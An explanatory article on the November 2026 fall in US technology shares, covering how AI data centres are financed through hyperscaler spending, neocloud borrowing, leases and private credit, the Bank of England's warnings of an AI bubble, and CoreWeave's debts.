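# The November 2026 fall in US technology shares and Andrew Bailey's warning of an AI bubble

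## How AI data centres are financed

On 5 November 2026 US technology shares had one of their worst days since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost $2.5 trillion in market value and went into a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Four days later Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, said in Zurich that artificial intelligence was helping the UK economy but that investors might be overvaluing its returns. If they were, the boom in AI shares was at least partly a bubble, meaning that prices rose beyond what later returns can justify.

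Most reports of the fall named the US midterm elections of 3 November as the immediate trigger. Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to curtail the building of AI data centres, which house the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Worries about how companies were paying for those buildings predated the elections. The two explanations are hard to separate, because blocking or delaying a data centre also threatens whoever lent the money for it.

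### Who pays

The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, and they pay for much of their building from profits. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), those four companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% in a year. For the whole of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion, a total of $720 to $740 billion. Some of that has little to do with AI, since Amazon's figure includes spending outside its cloud business. After the election, the analyst Dan Ives, quoted by Oreskovic, still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

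When a company builds a data centre from its profits, no outsider has to approve the site, and if it opens late, the loss falls on shareholders whose company has other income. By late 2026, hyperscalers were only partly funding construction this way. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies together had free cash flow of $62 billion over twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.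 They are strong borrowers, and Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026.

A neocloud is a smaller company, such as CoreWeave or Nebius, that rents out AI computing and borrows heavily to build it. It has no search engine or shopping business whose income could support it in a bad year. Apart from its chips, its main asset is a contract in which a customer promises to pay for computing over several years, and it uses that contract to get loans. Nebius, for example, arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup in October 2026, partly to buy chips. The company still owes interest if the customer leaves or the site opens late.

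Property developers put up buildings and lease them to either type of company. Hyperscalers also use partnerships that borrow on their behalf. For its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, Meta kept 20% of a joint venture and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80%. The venture raised more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, the owners' money, which takes losses first. Meta rents the campus and does not record the venture's debt as its own, as ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* explains. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*. A hyperscaler's reported debt therefore understates how much it has promised to pay.

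Much of this money is private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. In another BIS paper, *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected AI companies to move from operating cash to debt, with private credit taking a fast-growing share. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that the Bank of England put AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026 at about $450 billion by early September.

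### One debt-funded project, step by step

A developer begins with land and power. It has no customer yet, so a lender considers the land's resale value and the strength of the developer's backers, according to *Infrastructure Insights* (2026), a guide from the Loan Market Association, a trade body. The guide calls power the most significant constraint on development and financing. Projects built in 2022 had taken five years from the request for a grid connection to the start of operations, against fewer than three in 2008, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A lender who doubts the connection date can decline to lend, and the developer then has to fund the land with equity.

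Data centres also need permits, which politics can delay. New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscaler data centres for up to a year from 14 July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* that the number of local bans across the United States rose above 500 that month. A lender can withhold the money until the permits are granted, or lend sooner and charge extra for the risk of delay.

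The tenant usually signs the lease before the large loan is made, because lenders want to read the lease first. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025), by lawyers at the firm Skadden, lists the lease among the documents that lenders typically require before funding, along with a construction contract that caps the price. The lease matters because the rent repays the debt. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) even treats the rating of a data-centre bond (an agency's grade of how likely repayment is) as a rating of the lease. The tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent limit how high the rating can be. Within that limit, the terms of the lease matter. A 15-year term supports more debt than a short one with options to renew, and a tenant's right to leave at will makes the lease close to useless as security.

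Two bond sales by the same developer, about six weeks apart, suggest how much a tenant's credit quality affects borrowing costs. At Beacon Point in Texas, a hyperscaler leased the space directly, while at River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent of a tenant without a credit rating. Investors accepted about 0.2 percentage points less interest on the Beacon Point bonds, a difference of $2 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Clifford Chance, which advises on such deals, cautions that timing and construction terms also differed. The gap is wider when the tenant is a neocloud without a guarantor. Lenders then make more conservative assumptions or insist on a guarantor. Google, for example, conditionally promised to cover the rent of the neocloud Fluidstack at a site that the developer TeraWulf was building.

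Once a developer has a signed lease, it can take out a construction loan, typically for three to five years. The loan covers part of the cost and equity covers the rest. The Real Deal's *Databank snaps up 2b construction loan for data center build* (2026) describes an ordinary case, a $2 billion loan for three buildings near Dallas, all of them already leased. Lenders often release the money in instalments as the building passes agreed milestones, and the developer's backers may have to guarantee completion. If work falls behind, the lender can withhold the next instalment until the owners put in more equity. Developers that want money faster, or a larger loan than banks will make, turn to private credit.

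The chips in an AI data centre usually have their own loan. The building's shell costs roughly $8 million to $14 million per megawatt of power capacity, and the total rises to $21 million to $31 million with chips and servers, according to Cleary Gottlieb, so more than half the money goes into equipment that ages quickly. The building lasts for decades, while a chip lasts perhaps seven years, and some in the industry think only three. Lenders therefore offer loans of up to five years and are cautious about how much they lend against the chips. Chipmakers often guarantee the senior debt that buys the chips, as well as the building's long-term rent, Reuters reported. Lenders can also add conditions about where chips go. In November 2026 Citigroup and JPMorgan put terms on US export rules into a loan for Bridge Data Centres, as Dina (2026) reported in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain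 data centre loan*.

The last step is refinancing. Once the site is open and the tenant pays rent, the construction risk is gone and a cheaper long-term loan can replace the construction loan. Blue Owl lent $975 million to refinance a fully leased 72-megawatt site in Northern Virginia, according to CommercialSearch's *Affinius, Corscale JV Lands $975M Refi for NoVa Data Center*. Developers can also use securitisation, selling investors notes that are repaid from the rents of one or more sites. Those notes often amount to 65% to 70% of the property's value, ArentFox Schiff writes. To repay a construction loan of 80% of the building cost with such notes, a developer therefore needs the finished site to be worth at least 14% more than it cost, or has to find new equity. The construction loan falls due on a fixed date, so the developer has to accept whatever terms lenders offer that year.

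### What interest and delay do to one site

In a hypothetical example, a data centre costs $1 billion, of which lenders provide $800 million and the owners $200 million. Once open, it earns $130 million a year before interest. For simplicity, the example assumes that the owners draw the whole loan at the start, repay none of the principal and pay no tax.

| | Interest at 7% | Interest at 15% |
|---|---|---|
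| Yearly interest | $56 million | $120 million |
| Left for the owners each year | $74 million | $10 million |
| Return on their $200 million | 37% | 5% |
| Interest due in a year's delay, with no earnings | $56 million | $120 million |
| Time to earn that interest back after opening | about 9 months | 12 years |

The site earns 13% on its total cost. Borrowing raises the owners' return if the loan's interest rate is below 13% and lowers it if the rate is higher. At 16.25%, interest takes all of the site's earnings. On real projects, borrowing costs have been moving closer to returns. In *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese-language article on data-centre lending, 董 reported that the developer CleanSpark sold 7.875% bonds at a discount in 2026 to build for Meta, and that a project needing a 12% return stops making sense as its borrowing cost nears that level.

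A year's delay costs $130 million in missed earnings at either interest rate. At 7%, the owners must also find $56 million to cover the interest, a little over a quarter of their original stake. At 15%, they must find $120 million, which would take twelve years of normal operation to recover. If the lender instead adds the unpaid interest to the loan, the debt at 7% grows to $856 million, and the site still earns about $70 million a year after interest. At 15%, the debt grows to $920 million and yearly interest rises to $138 million, so a site that was barely profitable loses $8 million a year even with a paying tenant. The delay may also give the tenant a right to cancel, which the table does not include.

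A lender can protect itself by lending less at the same rate. If it lends $600 million at 7%, the owners keep $88 million a year on a stake of $400 million, so their return drops from 37% to 22%. They also have to raise another $200 million before work starts, which a small developer, unlike a hyperscaler, often can't do.

### How fear among lenders shows up, and where it spreads

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on safe government debt. Meta's Hyperion bonds paid about 225 basis points, or 2.25 percentage points, over US Treasuries when investors bought them in October 2025. The total cost of a loan can rise because government rates rise, which affects all borrowers, or because the spread widens, which reflects something about the borrower. By 9 November 2026 the spread on ten-year hyperscaler debt had widened by about 50 basis points since January, against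 roughly 20 for high-quality industrial companies outside AI, according to a Bank of America analyst quoted by Reuters. On the $800 million loan above, 50 basis points would add $4 million a year, a small increase that leaves the cost far below that in the 15% column. Lenders are charging the strongest companies in the business a wider spread, though part of the reason may be the large quantity of bonds on offer.

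When spreads widen, the market price of a company's existing fixed-rate bonds falls, but the interest it pays on them stays the same. The company pays the new rate when it next borrows. This affects neoclouds sooner than most companies because they borrow so often.

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly premium, as with insurance, and the swap's price rises when default looks more likely. If the premium is 5% of the insured debt, and holders expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the seller breaks even at a yearly default probability of about 8% (5% ÷ 60%). The default probability investors actually expect is probably lower, since sellers want compensation for the risk and lenders who already hold too much of one company's debt may pay extra for protection. The price of CoreWeave's five-year swaps reached a record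 on 5 November, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

Credit problems hurt chipmakers first by reducing orders, because a neocloud that can't borrow doesn't buy chips. A chipmaker's sales depend on how much computing capacity its customers add, not how much they already have. If data centre builders only keep their spending level, the chipmaker loses the growth that investors have already paid for in its share price. If a neocloud fails, a chipmaker that guaranteed its loan also owes the lender money, besides losing a customer. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, brought in the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock and KKR for a $500 billion financing effort in August 2026, which makes its business more dependent on its customers' credit. Power suppliers are exposed mainly through orders. Shares in GE Vernova, which makes turbines, and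 Constellation Energy, which sells electricity, fell on 5 November along with those of the neoclouds.

Banks are also exposed because they lend to the private investment vehicles that lend to data centres. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes how refinancing trouble or a call on a guarantee could affect banks through these loans. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought the risks to financial stability, the financial system's ability to keep working through large losses, looked moderate. They also noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets were pricing in.

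Falling chip shares alone can't show that credit was the cause. Widespread permit refusals would also cut chip orders, even if lenders were calm at first, and the delays would then frighten lenders. The rates lenders charged and the loans they refused before anyone had voted are better evidence of a separate strain in financing.

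## The Bank of England's warnings from November 2025 to October 2026

By the time Bailey spoke in Zurich, the Bank of England had been warning about the price of AI shares for thirteen months. In late 2025 officials mostly compared share prices with historical levels. By the autumn of 2026 they worried at least as much about debt, both the loans that fund data centres and the money investors borrow to buy shares.

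### The FPC and the Financial Stability Board

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. The law that created it came into force in April 2013, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee worked mostly on banks in its early years, its member Liz Oakes told an industry conference in May 2026. Banks had to rebuild their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and the Bank tested that capital every year.

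The FPC can make UK banks hold more capital, but it has no power over Nvidia's share price or over a New York fund that lends to a neocloud. When it warns about US technology companies, it is concerned with whether British institutions could take the losses and keep lending. A separate body, the Monetary Policy Committee, sets interest rates.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and promotes common rules, which national authorities then have to adopt (FSB, 2026). He took over as chair on 1 July 2025 (FSB, 2025). The chair writes to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, before they meet. Those letters reach the people who supervise lenders in the United States as well as in Britain.

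### October to December 2025: from share prices to debt

According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and could have a material effect on the UK. The committee found that share prices looked stretched on several measures and that investors were accepting less reward for risk than in June. US valuations were near record highs. A few large companies also made up a growing part of the share indices, which left markets exposed if people became less hopeful about AI, the committee wrote in a passage quoted in Computing's *AI bubble heading for ‘market correction’ warns Bank of England*. Savers whose pension funds track an index own shares in those companies whatever they think of AI.

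By 6 November 2025, a year before Zurich, Bailey was already arguing that AI could be a real advance and its shares still too expensive. *BoE's Bailey* (Schomberg, Milliken and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after the Bank left interest rates unchanged that day, he said AI was more likely than not to be the next big source of productivity growth. He also said that "we could have a bubble", because markets were pricing an uncertain future stream of returns, and that the two statements were not inconsistent. The Bank's Monetary Policy Report, published the same day, called share valuations stretched by historical standards, especially for AI companies. Bailey did not estimate how far prices had overshot.

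On 2 December, the FPC added AI companies' debt to its warnings. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), it judged US share valuations to be close to the most stretched since the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, and UK valuations close to the most stretched since the financial crisis of 2008. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and wrote that outside financing, mostly debt, would cover about half. If share prices fell after so much lending, lenders as well as shareholders would lose money.

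Credit spreads were narrow by historical standards that week, even though two US companies in the car industry had recently defaulted. One of them, First Brands, had disclosed more than $10 billion of liabilities, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FPC saw weaknesses in both cases that it had flagged before, such as high borrowing, loose lending standards and complex structures that hid who would bear a loss. Neither company was connected to AI, but the committee used them to show how a default can surprise many kinds of lender at once.

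Bailey was more reassuring than the report when he spoke to journalists that day. According to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*, he said that AI companies, unlike those of the dot-com years, had positive cash flows and were "not created on hope", but that not all of them would win. The cash-flow argument was strongest for the hyperscalers and never applied well to neoclouds. It weakened once free cash flow at Alphabet and Amazon turned negative in 2026.

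The FPC also lowered its benchmark for bank capital that day, from around 14% to around 13% of risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, counted more heavily the riskier they are). It was the first such cut since the financial crisis, the BBC reported. Lowering the benchmark while warning of a possible crash makes sense if the FPC thought that UK banks could survive one. Its stated reasons were that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks had become less important to the financial system and that risk measurement had improved. The FPC left its main tool against a boom, the countercyclical capital buffer, at 2%. This is an extra capital requirement that it can raise in good times and release in bad ones. The buffer was still 2% after the FPC's September 2026 meeting, despite ten months of stronger warnings.

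### February to August 2026: complacency, war and borrowed money

Bailey spoke as both Governor and FSB chair at a conference in AlUla, Saudi Arabia, on 8 February. He said technology share prices were an important reason why financial conditions were easy despite bouts of volatility and rising government bond yields. In *The world today*, Bailey (2026) saw fear of missing out among investors, backed by arguments that "this time is different", and concluded that there was a risk of some complacency. He also cited the International Monetary Fund, which listed disappointment over AI's productivity gains as one of four threats to the world economy.

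Most of what Bailey said about AI in AlUla was hopeful. Britain's potential growth rate had fallen from about 2.5% a year to about 1.5% over the past fifteen years, mainly because productivity grew more slowly. His best guess was that AI and robotics might reverse this. He regarded them as the next general purpose technology, one that changes many industries, often over decades, as electricity did. He called himself a "realistic optimist". Companies had made more progress with AI on well-defined tasks than on ambitious goals, and steam engines, electricity and the internet had all taken a long time to raise growth.

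Slow progress matters a lot for share prices, even if the technology eventually does everything its backers hope. An investor who wants a 10% annual return will pay $62 today for $100 of profit in five years, but only $39 if the profit takes ten. A five-year delay therefore cuts the value of the share by 38%, even though the profit is the same. This is one way Bailey's optimism about AI and his doubts about AI shares can both be right.

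War in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices and government bond yields. On 27 March, the FPC judged that the shock was likely to interact with the weaknesses it had already found in government debt, share prices and private credit, as the Bank of England recorded. Valuations were particularly stretched for US technology companies focused on AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes FPC record* (2026). From then on, the committee worried less about AI shares falling on their own than about several problems occurring together.

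Leverage in equity markets, or borrowing to make larger investments, rose substantially between December and July, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026) reported that the Bank also found AI shares "more stretched" than before, while UK lenders and consumers remained resilient.

Bailey took the same concern to the G20 in a letter published on 31 August. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, he wrote that the financial system was still absorbing the energy shock but that markets remained open to a disorderly correction that could spread across borders. High borrowing could "amplify a future market correction". Alencar (2026), in *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*, took this to mean borrowing to fund the AI boom. The law firm A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to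 G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) instead ties the concern to leverage in equity markets, which means investors borrowing to hold shares rather than developers borrowing to finance buildings.

The investor's loan can quickly make a fall in share prices larger. Suppose an investor buys $100 of shares, borrowing $50 from a broker who requires the investor's own stake to be at least half the shares' value. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $80 and the stake is $30. The investor must add cash or sell $20 of shares, a quarter of those left, to repay part of the loan. If many investors sell on the same day, prices fall further and brokers demand more cash. A data-centre loan takes longer to have an effect, since the lender may not find out for months that a tenant can't pay.

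### 30 September to 16 October 2026

On 30 September the Bank published the record of the FPC's 25 September meeting. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the committee thought linked weaknesses had become more likely to give way. Government bond yields in several advanced economies were at levels not seen since 2008, but prices had mostly adjusted gradually. On Lyon's account in *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (2026), the Middle East conflict was the biggest change since the summer, and the committee thought it had made a simultaneous fall in credit and share markets more likely.

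The Bank's newest debt figure, about $450 billion issued by early September, came from the same record. Dina reported that this was more than double the total for all of 2025. It was also a faster pace than the estimate the FPC had cited in December, at least on a rough comparison. Half of $5 trillion over five years is $500 billion a year, while $450 billion in a little over eight months is roughly $650 billion a year. Some of the difference may only mean that companies borrowed early or replaced old loans. The figure also doesn't show whether the borrowers can repay.

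Two separate warnings about AI came out that day, one about share prices and one about the models themselves. Bailey published an essay on the most advanced models, which he feared could help attackers break into banks and payment systems, and he called for rigorous testing before release. The FPC discussed this danger too. Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported its view that the technology was escalating risks to stability and making them more intertwined. This danger does not imply that AI shares are overpriced. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a model that can break into a bank is also a capable product.

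Bailey discussed share prices again in a BBC interview the next day, saying, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." He said every company was priced to be a winner, but history suggested that some would lose. As an example, he said that Netscape, not Google, had been the first market leader in internet search, and that "not everybody always wins". (Netscape in fact made a web browser. A better example would have been AltaVista, a search engine that Google overtook.) If three companies compete for a market that will be worth $300 billion to the winner, and investors price each of them as the winner, their combined valuation is $900 billion. At least two of the three shares must then fall, even if the market is as large as investors hoped.

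Bailey did not say when the correction would come or how large it would be, and he had already made the point about winners in December. He was firmer now, telling the BBC that the Bank expected "some shocks" to markets. The committee's debt figure was stronger evidence, though.

Bailey spoke more broadly in Istanbul on 8 October, in a speech listed on the Bank of England's *Speeches* page as "Financial resilience in an age of repeated shocks". According to Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası Başkanı Bailey*, he said the financial system had held up so far, but slower growth, repeated supply shocks and changing markets meant that nobody could take this for granted. People should prepare, he said, for a world in which larger shocks were not the exception. He pointed to the war in the Middle East, which had left growth, inflation and interest rates highly uncertain. He was arguing for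 stronger defences against any shock, with AI as one possible source among several.

About a week later, Bailey was more positive about the UK economy. Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported on 16 October that he found it more resilient than expected, amid signs of AI investment. He said much the same in Zurich about AI and UK activity, so both parts of his Zurich message were public before US technology shares fell.

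### How a fall in US AI shares could reach Britain

The first route is through losses at funds and lenders. British pension funds and insurers that own US shares lose money when those shares fall. Lenders lose money if AI companies then fail to repay. In December 2025 the Bank wrote, in a passage that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC quoted, that material losses on AI lending could spill over to credit conditions in the UK. Even a British bank that hasn't lent to a data centre may lend less to all funds if it can't tell which ones hold the bad loans.

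Forced selling could then spread the losses to markets unrelated to AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) describes this process in its headline judgements. A sharp fall in one market leads banks and other investors to cut their risks at the same time and sell what they can at low prices. Credit spreads widen, and British households and companies find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

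The FPC saw the clearest weak point in the market for gilts, which are UK government bonds. In November 2025 hedge funds owed close to £100 billion borrowed against gilts, and a small number of funds owed more than 90% of it. Lenders often lent all or nearly all of the bonds' value for very short periods, so the funds had to renew their loans constantly. If lenders began to hold back 2% of the bonds' value, the funds would have to find about £2 billion in cash or sell gilts to reduce their loans. Losses on US shares could prompt lenders to make that change. In September 2026 the FPC still described this borrowing as stable but elevated.

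The second route is higher borrowing costs, which follow from those sales. When investors sell gilts heavily, yields rise and mortgage rates tend to follow. Companies that depend on private credit or other high-risk loans would soon face higher costs, because a larger share of their debt falls due within a few years. The BBC reported in December 2025 that the Bank already expected 3.9 million mortgage holders to refinance at higher rates by 2028.

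Gilt yields would not necessarily rise, however. In many share-price falls, investors buy government bonds for safety, which pushes yields down and makes borrowing cheaper. The FPC was concerned that markets might not move together in the usual way and that hedge funds might have to sell. Bailey similarly noted in AlUla that some traditional safe havens had been moving closely with risky assets.

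The third route is lower wealth and spending. The FPC did not include household wealth in its headline judgements of December 2025. Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor, described the route most clearly at the November 2025 press conference, when he said a bursting bubble would tighten financial conditions and weaken global demand, with "spillovers back to the UK". Americans who feel poorer buy less, including from British companies. A halt to data-centre building would also cut demand. MEXC reported that the Bank attributed half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 to AI-related spending. The BBC pointed out that a fall in share prices can also shrink British savings and pensions.

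Weaker demand also reduces inflation, as the Bank noted in its Monetary Policy Report that day, so the Monetary Policy Committee might be able to cut interest rates and partly offset the harm from Ramsden's route. This remedy looked more promising in late 2025 than a year later, when the energy shock had raised inflation and bond yields. The relatively low debt of British borrowers lessens the risk from all three routes. Companies' net debt was 134% of their earnings in December 2025, compared with 166% at its peak during the Covid pandemic and 230% after the financial crisis.

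### What the Bank's stress tests cover

The FPC's confidence in UK banks rested largely on the 2025 stress test. The Bank imagined a severe global supply shock in which inflation rose, central banks raised interest rates and many countries fell into deep recession. In this scenario, UK unemployment doubled and the economy shrank by 5%. The banks' main measure of capital fell from 14.5% of risk-weighted assets to 11.0%, and the Bank did not require any of them to raise more. An AI crash would probably look different, since it would start with falling share prices and weaker demand, and inflation would be more likely to fall than rise. The result is good evidence that banks can bear heavy losses, but weaker evidence about hedge funds and private credit funds, which the test did not cover.

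The Bank uses system-wide exploratory scenarios to examine how banks, insurers and funds would behave in a crisis and whether their combined reactions would make it worse. In December 2025 its Financial Policy Committee supported plans for such an exercise on private markets, including private credit. Private credit finances many data centres, so the exercise may capture part of the AI risk, although it covers private lending and investment in general. In October 2026 the Bank was reportedly considering an AI shock as one option for its next system-wide test but had not decided. Such a test could show whether funds that lost money on US technology shares would all try to sell the same gilts.

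## Borrowing costs and lenders' caution in September and October 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Its rate-setting committee voted 12 to 0 for the rise (Federal Reserve, 2026). The rise was the first since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026), and Fed officials now expected inflation of 3.7% for the year, against a target of 2%. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to say what would come next, but the Fed expected one more rise by the end of the year, according to Fitzgerald's *US Federal Reserve raises interest rates for first time in three years* (2026). The central banks of the euro area and Japan also raised rates that month, according to 第一财经's *全球央行独立性为何关键？* (2026).

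The Fed controls the overnight borrowing rate, but a data centre's owners borrow for years, so the rate they pay follows longer-term government bonds, whose yields depend on what investors expect of inflation and Fed policy over that time. The yield on 30-year US Treasuries touched 5.63% on 14 October, according to 鲍, in *CoreWeave股价暴跌15%债券入困境，马斯克惊呼“吓人”，CEO称订单储备强劲*, a Chinese-language report. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, put bond yields at their highest in more than 20 years and blamed the Iran war and oil prices, as well as the Fed's tightening. The September rise was small by itself, since a quarter of a point on an $800 million loan costs $2 million a year.

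The data-centre building boom probably helped to push up interest rates, including the builders' own borrowing costs. Warsh said heavy bond sales by technology companies were crowding the market and were one reason Treasury yields had risen, 董 reported. Donald Kohn, a former vice-chair of the Fed, told a conference in Shanghai in October that AI investment adds to inflation because it raises demand before it raises supply. He said this was one reason the Fed had tightened, according to *转型中的央行* (亓, 2026).

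Some investors had tired of AI bonds before the Fed moved. In July a Goldman Sachs trader, Jeffrey Papai, wrote that the market was struggling to absorb AI-related bonds after $75 billion of them in a month, and that as little as $25 billion could now strain it, according to 赵 (2026) in *AI债务泡沫要破了？*. But borrowing was still getting cheaper for riskier projects at the start of the summer. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk (low-rated) bonds for a CoreWeave data centre at 7%, compared with 10% for a similar sale in November 2025.

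### From the record of 6 October to Intel's fall

Shareholders took little notice at first. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, set a record on 6 October, almost three weeks after the Fed raised interest rates.

Investors' mood worsened on 14 October, after US inflation came in higher than expected and the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of a CoreWeave bond yielding 15%. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15% that day, Dell's by more than 11%, Nebius's by 10% and Oracle's by about 9%, 鲍 reported. On 15 October the Nasdaq Composite fell to nearly its lowest in a month. CNA's *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (2026) attributed the fall to new signs of inflation and fear that rising interest rates would hurt AI investment.

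On 16 October the index lost another 2.15%, and the broader S&P 500 lost 1.09%. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* attributed the day's selling to worries about AI companies' borrowing. Oil prices also rose more than 3% on fears about Middle Eastern supplies, and a strategist quoted in The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026) thought investors were being cautious before the weekend. Over the week the Nasdaq Composite fell 4.5% and the S&P 500 only 1.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026). Oil and inflation hurt most companies, so the gap suggests a worry specific to technology. That worry could have been about interest rates rather than debt, because technology shares tend to react more than others when rates rise.

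Shares recovered early the next week but dropped again on Thursday 22 October, the Nasdaq's worst day since June according to a market blog post, *AI spending doubts return as Nasdaq suffers its worst day since June* (Mark, 2026). The data-centre landlords Digital Realty and Equinix fell, as did Applied Digital and the server maker Super Micro. *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that investors were rethinking both how fast data centres would be built and what they would cost to finance. It did not give the size of the falls or name any new event behind them. Only the cost is directly a financing worry, but a slower schedule can also put a loan in trouble.

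Intel's shares plunged on 30 October, but this is weak evidence about credit, since a chipmaker can disappoint investors for many reasons unrelated to its customers' loans. The large technology companies' shares had also tumbled after they reported their third-quarter results. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, attributed this to their plans to keep spending heavily. Late on 30 October the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on the credit of Meta, one of the richest companies in the business, from stable to negative. This was a judgement about Meta's ability to repay its debts, and S&P cited negative cash flow and uncertainty over capital expenditure.

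### CoreWeave's debts

Reports of what CoreWeave owed ranged from $36 billion to $72 billion, mostly because they counted different things. *CoreWeave investor explains* (Edwards, 2026) gives $35.6 billion of debt and $16.3 billion of lease liabilities at the end of June, about $52 billion in total. In mid-October, Reuters put the debt alone at about $50 billion, close to the $22 billion of bonds and $26 billion of loans counted by the data firm LSEG. These debt figures may be higher than June's because some of the loans were made later or had not been fully drawn. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of $72 billion for all liabilities.

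The bond in Palihapitiya's chart falls due in 2032 and pays 9.625% a year. CoreWeave sold it in June at a yield of 9.675%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). By 14 October it traded below 80 cents on the dollar. Someone who pays $80 for $100 of the debt receives $9.625 a year, or 12% of the price, and gains another $20 in 2032 if CoreWeave repays in full. Together those come to about 15% a year.

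Nearly all of that rise came from a wider credit spread. CoreWeave's yield went up by more than five percentage points in four months, and Treasury yields would have had to start near zero in June to account for it. The spread passed 10 percentage points, a common threshold for calling a bond distressed. Borrowing $1 billion on those terms would cost about $54 million a year more than in June.

Most of CoreWeave's borrowing was cheaper than this because lenders had a claim on particular customer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) analyzed seven such loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that the cash from each contract goes first to the loan for that contract. Only what remains reaches the parent company, which has to pay the interest on unsecured bonds such as the one due in 2032. A holder of that bond can therefore lose money even if every contract lender is repaid.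 Rike and Buchanan (2026) wrote in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carried a rate of 7%. The 96% is hard to reconcile with LSEG's figure of $22 billion in bonds, but an average rate near 7% is plausible. CoreWeave's net interest was $640 million in the second quarter, or about $2.6 billion a year, which is 7.2% of its debt in June.

That interest equalled about 25% of the quarter's revenue and had more than doubled in a year. Principal also falls due well before 2032. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, at the third quarter's pace, between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 lies outside the seven contract loans, so the parent has to find that money elsewhere. Analysts' average forecast was for free cash flow of minus $25 billion in 2026, minus $28 billion in 2027 and minus $71 billion over the three years to 2028, 鲍 reported. On those forecasts, CoreWeave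 could repay old loans on time only if lenders kept making new ones or customers paid in advance.

CoreWeave leases many buildings for 15 years or more and rents out the computing for shorter terms. Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, asked why customers would renew if there were a glut. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson argued that CoreWeave's growth destroys value. He calculated that the company borrows at about 9% and earns about 1% on what it invests, and would earn 4% to 5% if it met its own target. The 1% may understate CoreWeave's returns, because its many unfinished sites cost money and earn nothing yet. But even 5% is less than the 7% that CoreWeave pays on its cheaper loans.

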